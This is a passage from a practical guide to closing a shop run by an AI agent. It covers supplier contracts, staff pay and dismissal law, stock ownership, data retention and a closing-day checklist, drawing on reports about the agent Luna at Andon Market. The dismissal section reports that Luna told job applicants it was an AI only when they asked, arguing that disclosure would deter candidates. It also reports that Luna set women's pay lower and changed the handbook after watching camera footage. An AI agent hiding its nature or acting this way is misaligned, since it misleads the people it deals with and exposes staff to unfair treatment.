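- the name, phone number and spending limit of the caretaker;
- the name of the person who can restore the agent's authority.

The notice should ask for a reply, because the operator may later have to prove that the supplier received it. It should not say that the shop will ignore its contracts, since the supplier could treat that as a breach and claim damages immediately. Even a careful notice may worry a supplier. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a supplier with reasonable grounds for doubt can demand assurance that the shop will perform, and can treat the contract as broken if none comes within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 30 days. The caretaker should therefore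 be ready to show that the shop has the money.

### Terms to agree at the start

An operator has the most bargaining power before signing.

| Term | Benefit to the operator | Why the other side may object |
|---|---|---|
| Break clause | The shop can leave the lease after a fixed notice period | The landlord may face months without rent |
| Liability cap | The shop owes no more than an agreed sum if it breaches | The supplier's real loss may be higher |
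| Named human contact | Warnings and disputes reach a person | Extra administration, but little else |
| Right to cancel on a halt | The shop can drop orders after the agent stops | The operator decides when to stop the agent |

Suppose the landlord offers a break clause with three months' notice for an extra $300 a month, or $10,800 over the full lease. If the shop closes after 12 months, it will have paid $4,500 extra by the end of the notice period, but it will owe $33,000 less ($24,000 instead of the $57,000 claim). If the shop will either close then or stay for the full lease, the clause is worth buying when the chance of closing is above about 27%.

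A right to cancel on a halt is harder to obtain because the operator could abuse it. If the price of candles fell from $6 to $4, an operator who had ordered 150 could press the kill switch, cancel the order and buy them elsewhere for $300 less. A supplier might accept the clause if it applied only to halts of at least seven days and required the shop to pay for work already done.

The supplier may want its own right to cancel when the agent stops. A British supplier would have to use that right before the customer entered liquidation, because section 233B suspends termination rights that arose before then. This could encourage suppliers to cancel quickly, when the caretaker most needs deliveries to continue. The operator can reduce that risk by giving suppliers a right to demand payment in advance instead.

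## Staff, stock and data when the business closes

Employees of a closing shop can generally claim unpaid wages only from their employer, so the caretaker first has to know which company employs them. At Andon Market, the employer is Andon Labs, although Luna told the news site Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop.

This arrangement protects the staff, because their pay doesn't depend on the shop's sales, but it moves a cost to the operator. If the operator of the example shop employed the two workers directly, their $15,000 of notice and final pay would come from the operator's own money. That pay would depend on the wind-down reserve if the shop's separate company employed them.

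California courts also treat a company as an employer if it controls a worker's wages, hours or working conditions, even if another company signed the employment contract. If the shop's company signs the contracts but the operator runs the agent that sets shifts and pay, the staff might have a claim against both.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026, on Luna's recommendation, Andon Labs dismissed the employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the handbook that Luna wrote and then lost, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). TechFeed, summarising an article from The Decoder, reports that Luna wrote this rule six days before hiring the worker.

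The employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no steps to dismiss the employee.

Barmann describes other problems besides lateness. Luna first approved and then forbade a trip to buy snacks with the company card, and the employee went anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

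Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its own rules and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

The dismissal may well have been justified. A co-worker told Pirate Wires that the employee was unreliable, and Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would have acted much earlier. But the case is weak evidence that an agent can make such decisions alone, because asking whether someone is "really the right fit" hints that they are not. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found the most advanced ones agreed with Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the same hint,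 the models may have agreed partly because of it.

### Dismissing staff during a closure

In a full closure everyone loses their job for the same reason, so an agent has little to decide about whom to dismiss. Mistakes of memory and timing are the greater danger. The Next Web reports that the day after Andon Market opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. During a wind-down, a similar mistake could lead an agent to dismiss a clerk by email two weeks before the closing sale ends. The clerk might reasonably believe the email, since the agent normally gives the instructions.

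An agent could also hire someone for a shop that is about to close. After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and was possibly under-qualified. Once the directors decide to close, the operator's software should block the agent from sending job offers or dismissals. The agent can still add up hours and draft letters, but a person should set the dates and tell the staff.

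### Rules on automated employment decisions

Fortune (2025) reported in July that Colorado had passed a law on AI in employment and that California was working on its own bills. Colorado later postponed its law to June 2026, and employers there need to check which version now applies. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to dismiss people. Other rules have since taken effect.

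| Place | Main rule | Does it cover a two-person shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers must tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and must not use it in ways that discriminate | Yes |
| California, discrimination rules | Since October 2025, discrimination law expressly covers automated decisions, and employers must keep the related records for four years | Only if the employer has at least five employees in all |
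| California, privacy rules | From January 2027, businesses must give notice of certain automated decisions, including dismissals | Not normally, because the rules apply to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in data |
| UK | Since February 2026, employers have had more freedom to leave important decisions to software, but must tell the person and offer human review | Yes |
| EU | Employers generally may not leave such decisions to software alone, with some exceptions | Yes |

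A decision reviewed by a human still counts as fully automated under British and EU rules unless the reviewer has a real chance to change the result. A manager who approves every recommendation with one click would probably not meet that test.

The duty to inform people could also apply to an agent like Luna, which sometimes told job applicants it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said that disclosing this would put off good candidates. In Illinois, that reason would not excuse an employer from informing applicants.

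### What staff are owed

California requires an employer to pay all final wages, including unused holiday, on the day it dismisses someone. If the employer wilfully pays late, it owes another day's wages for each day of delay, up to 30 days. Late payment can be wilful even without bad intent. A lack of money is generally no excuse, but an honest dispute about whether the wages are due can be.

Suppose each of the example shop's two employees earns $200 a day. Paying both ten days late would add $4,000 in penalties, and the maximum for the two would be $12,000. The wind-down plan has no spare cash to cover either amount. California can also hold an owner, director, officer or human manager personally liable for causing the late payment, and limited liability does not prevent this.

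The caretaker should check pay rates before calculating final pay. The magazine SUCCESS reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than a male employee's. The gap may have had a lawful reason, such as experience. If it didn't, a woman who worked 30 hours a week for 20 weeks would be owed another $1,200, and could be owed double that under California's equal pay law.

Large employers must also give advance notice of mass dismissals.

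| Rule | When it applies | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US WARN Act | An employer with at least 100 employees closes a site where at least 50 lose their jobs | 60 days |
| California's version | A site that has had at least 75 employees in the past year closes | 60 days |
| UK collective consultation | An employer plans at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days | 30 days, or 45 for at least 100 redundancies |

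These thresholds exclude a shop with two employees. They would usually also exclude an operator who closes ten such shops in the UK, because each shop normally counts as a separate establishment. That may change, since the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a second threshold, planned for 2027, that counts redundancies across all of an employer's establishments.

Employees of small shops still have individual rights. Most British employees are entitled to at least a week's notice after one month in the job, and to redundancy pay after two years. Most Californian employees have no statutory right to notice, but their contracts may promise it.

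**If the employer is insolvent**, US bankruptcy law gives priority to up to $17,150 of wages per employee, earned in the 180 days before the bankruptcy or the closure, whichever came first. If the example shop owes its two employees $7,500 each, both claims are within the limit, but the employees still have to wait for the trustee to pay.

The UK instead pays many of these debts from a state fund, the National Insurance Fund. It covers up to eight weeks of unpaid wages at no more than £751 a week, a maximum of £6,008, as well as some holiday, notice and redundancy pay. It then claims the money back from the company. The employer normally has to be in a formal insolvency procedure, so staff may get no wages from the fund if the directors just abandon the business.

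### Who owns the stock

The goods on a shop's shelves may not all belong to the shop.

| Kind of stock | Owner | What the caretaker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Bought and paid for | The shop | Sell it at any price |
| Held on consignment | The maker | Return it, or sell it on the agreed terms |
| Unpaid, with a retention-of-title clause | In the UK, the supplier until the shop pays. In the US, the shop, although the supplier has a claim on the goods | Pay for it or agree a return |
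| Pledged to a lender | The shop, subject to the lender's claim | Sell it to ordinary customers, but get the lender's consent for a bulk sale |

Selling consigned goods in the closing sale can cost more than it brings in. Suppose the example shop also has consigned art priced at $4,000 in total, and the artists are due 60% of that price, or $2,400. If the caretaker sells it all at a quarter of the price, the shop receives $1,000 and still owes the artists $2,400.

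Under American sales law, creditors of an insolvent shop can sometimes take goods held on consignment if the maker has not filed a public notice of ownership. The rule generally applies to deliveries worth at least $1,000. California protects fine art consigned to an art dealer, but this protection does not cover goods such as candles. Returning consigned goods before the shop becomes insolvent avoids the problem.

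A retention-of-title clause states that the supplier owns the goods until the buyer pays. In the UK, the supplier can usually recover unpaid goods it can identify. If 50 unpaid candles share a shelf with 50 identical ones the shop has paid for, the supplier and the shop may argue about which are which. Labelling deliveries by invoice prevents this. In the US, such a clause gives the supplier only a security interest, which normally needs a public filing to rank ahead of other creditors.

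California also regulates bulk sales. If a shop sells more than half its stock outside its ordinary trade, the buyer may have to give the shop's creditors public notice at least 12 business days before the sale. Sales of assets worth less than $10,000 are exempt, so the example shop could probably sell its stock to a dealer for $5,000 without this delay.

### Why unsold stock fetches so little

Stock usually loses most of its value when a shop has to sell it quickly. Suppose a dealer is pricing 100 candles that cost the shop $600 and had a shelf price of $12 each. The dealer expects to sell 60 of them for $8 each and the other 40 for $1 each, for a total of $520. Transport and selling fees take $200, and the dealer wants $110 for the work and the risk. The dealer therefore offers $210, or 35% of what the shop paid.

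At half price, a customer pays $6 for one of these candles, and the shop recovers the candle's full cost. So the caretaker should sell to customers first, while the staff are working out their notice, and call the dealer near the end. This works only if enough customers come in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report in which two people entered Andon Market during the first hour of an employee's shift and neither bought anything.

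An agent's bad purchases lower the stock's closing value further. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. At four a day, the covers would have lasted the staff about 250 days, so they had some value to a shop that stayed open. Few people would visit a gift shop to buy them, and a dealer might not pay enough to cover the transport.

According to Andon Labs' account, which Willison quotes, the Stockholm café had 120 eggs that staff could not cook without a stove. Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. In the EU, eggs have a best-before date no more than 28 days after laying, so they would pass it by the halfway point of an eight-week wind-down. Mona's tinned tomatoes would last longer, and another café could use them.

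The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, where customers could see nine litres of coconut milk and some industrial-sized bin bags. An operator can use the goods on such a shelf to make an early estimate of the loss at closing, because staff already know the business cannot use them.

Branded goods are also hard to resell, because a dealer has little use for hoodies with a closed shop's logo. Luna also could not reproduce its own logo, a moon face, consistently, so it varied slightly between products. The publicity around Andon Market might still attract a few collectors.

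The example shop's $20,000 of stock could break down like this:

| Stock | Cost | Share recovered | Closing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candles and games | $10,000 | 35% | $3,500 |
| Books and prints | $6,000 | 20% | $1,200 |
| Branded goods | $3,000 | 10% | $300 |
| Food | $1,000 | 0% | $0 |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **25%** | **$5,000** |

The shares are assumptions, which the operator can improve by asking a dealer for a price while the shop is still healthy. Some book suppliers take back unsold copies but pay in credit. A closing shop can use that credit only against what it owes the supplier, so the caretaker should ask for the rest in cash.

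### Food and restricted goods

The caretaker should sort food by date on the first day. In the UK a shop may sell food after its best-before date if it is still good, but commits an offence if it sells food after its use-by date. Food that won't sell in time can go to a charity. US law protects businesses from most claims over apparently safe food they donate in good faith.

Some other goods need a licence or a careful check:

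- **Alcohol and tobacco.** A business usually needs a current licence to sell them, so it should keep the licence until the stock has gone. The dealer may need one too.
- **Recalled products.** US law bans their sale at any price, including in bulk to a dealer.
- **Batteries and chemicals.** The shop may have to pay a specialist to take them away.

Agents can recognise obvious cases. When *Fortune*'s staff tested the purchasing agent Vendo, Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana, even though marijuana is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place. It also rejected a request on forged hotel letterhead, according to Lichtenberg. A recall is harder to catch because it may come months after the purchase. The caretaker should check the stock list against official recall notices before the closing sale.

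### Accounts, camera footage and customer records

The caretaker also needs any logins that only the agent holds. At Andon Market these could include the logins for Slack, the website and social media, which Luna listed among its tools in Andon Market's post. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives other companies' agents email, phone, banking and browser tools. An operator who rents such a platform should export its records before ending the subscription.

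The caretaker should close the agent's phone and email accounts last, because many other accounts send login codes to them. If the caretaker cancels the phone line first, nobody may be able to log in to the bank or the domain registrar.

| Item | Sell | Delete | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domain | Possibly, with the brand | Only after moving every account that uses its email | For a few years, at a small annual fee |
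| Cryptocurrency wallet | No, but move the money to the operator's wallet | Only once it is empty | The transaction history |
| Passwords | No | After closing each account | Those for accounts still in use, after changing them |
| Camera footage | No | After the usual storage period | Footage of an accident, a theft or a disputed shift |
| Customer records | Only if the law and the shop's promises allow it | When nobody needs them | Orders, refunds and complaints that could lead to a claim |
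| Payroll and tax records | No | After the legal period | About four years in California, and six for most company tax records in the UK |

If the shop's domain lapses, whoever registers it next can receive its email and use it to reset the passwords of forgotten accounts.

Staff, as well as the police, may need camera footage. SUCCESS reports that Luna reviewed security footage, saw an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour and then changed the handbook. If an employee challenges a dismissal for lateness, footage of the shop opening could support either side. The caretaker should save footage from the relevant days before the system records over it.

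**Selling a customer list** can break a promise to the people on it. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, for offering its customer data for sale after promising never to share it. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids such a sale, US law now requires an independent ombudsman to examine the sale and a court to approve it. In the UK and the EU, a buyer needs a lawful reason to use the data and normally has to tell the customers. The example shop's list would probably not sell for enough to justify these steps.

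### Deleting the agent's memory without destroying evidence

An operator has good reasons to delete the agent's stored notes when the shop closes. The notes may contain customers' addresses, a child's allergy or working passwords, and British and EU law require a business to delete personal data it no longer needs. Somebody could also use the notes to restart the agent.

The agent's notes may be the only record of a discount agreed by phone or the reason for a dismissal. In the US and England, a business must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. Under the US federal rules, if a party loses irreplaceable electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party destroyed the records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party.

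The two duties conflict less than they seem to, because British and EU data law let a business keep personal data that it needs for legal claims. The operator can keep one sealed copy and delete the rest:

1. Stop the agent from writing to its notes.
2. Copy the notes, messages, tool logs and instructions, and record the exact model and version.
3. Calculate a digital fingerprint of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.
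4. Encrypt the copy and require two people to open it.
5. Change every password that appears in the notes. Removing the passwords from the copy would alter the evidence.
6. Set a date to review the copy, such as four years after closing in California or six in the UK.
7. Delete the live notes, and ask the model's developer and other suppliers what they still hold.

A lawyer should approve the last step if anyone has made a claim. Suppliers may delete their logs automatically, so the operator should request them on the first day.

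The model's version is easy to overlook. The Next Web reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star says it was Claude Opus 4.8. An expert testing whether Luna treated the late employee fairly would need to know which is right, and whether the model changed during the months in question. Even then, rerunning the model would not prove what happened, because the same model can give different answers to the same text.

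The records will also have gaps. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, so a copy of its warnings alone would make the employee look far more punctual than they were. Till records and door sensor data can fill these gaps, and the operator should seal them with the notes.

### Closing day at the example shop

This checklist is for the last day of trading, at the end of week 4 in the wind-down plan. By then, the agent has been unable to make new commitments since day 1, and the staff and landlord already know the closing date.

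| Order | Task | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test that the agent still cannot order, pay or send messages | Log of the refused attempts |
| 2 | Check that the reserve account holds $38,000, including the $5,000 from the stock | Bank statement |
| 3 | Agree final hours and unused holiday with both employees | Signed timesheets |
| 4 | Close the till and the website's checkout after the last sale | Final sales report |
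| 5 | Pay the employees their $15,000 before they leave, which reduces the reserve to $23,000 | Payslips and payment confirmations |
| 6 | Return consigned art and unpaid goods that belong to suppliers | Signed receipts |
| 7 | Let the dealer collect only what the shop owns | Itemised list and receipt |
| 8 | Donate or throw away the remaining food, then empty and switch off the fridge | Photographs and the charity's receipt |
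| 9 | Save disputed camera footage and seal the copy of the agent's records | Digital fingerprint and the names of the two keyholders |
| 10 | Change the passwords on accounts that stay open, and move their recovery details to the operator | Updated account register |
| 11 | Put the caretaker's phone number on the door, the website and the automatic email reply | Photograph and a test email |
| 12 | Read the meters, set the alarm and lock up, but keep the insurance until the landlord has the keys | Meter photographs and the insurance certificate |

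If the money for the employees is missing at step 2, the caretaker should call the directors before the shop opens, because their wages are due that day.
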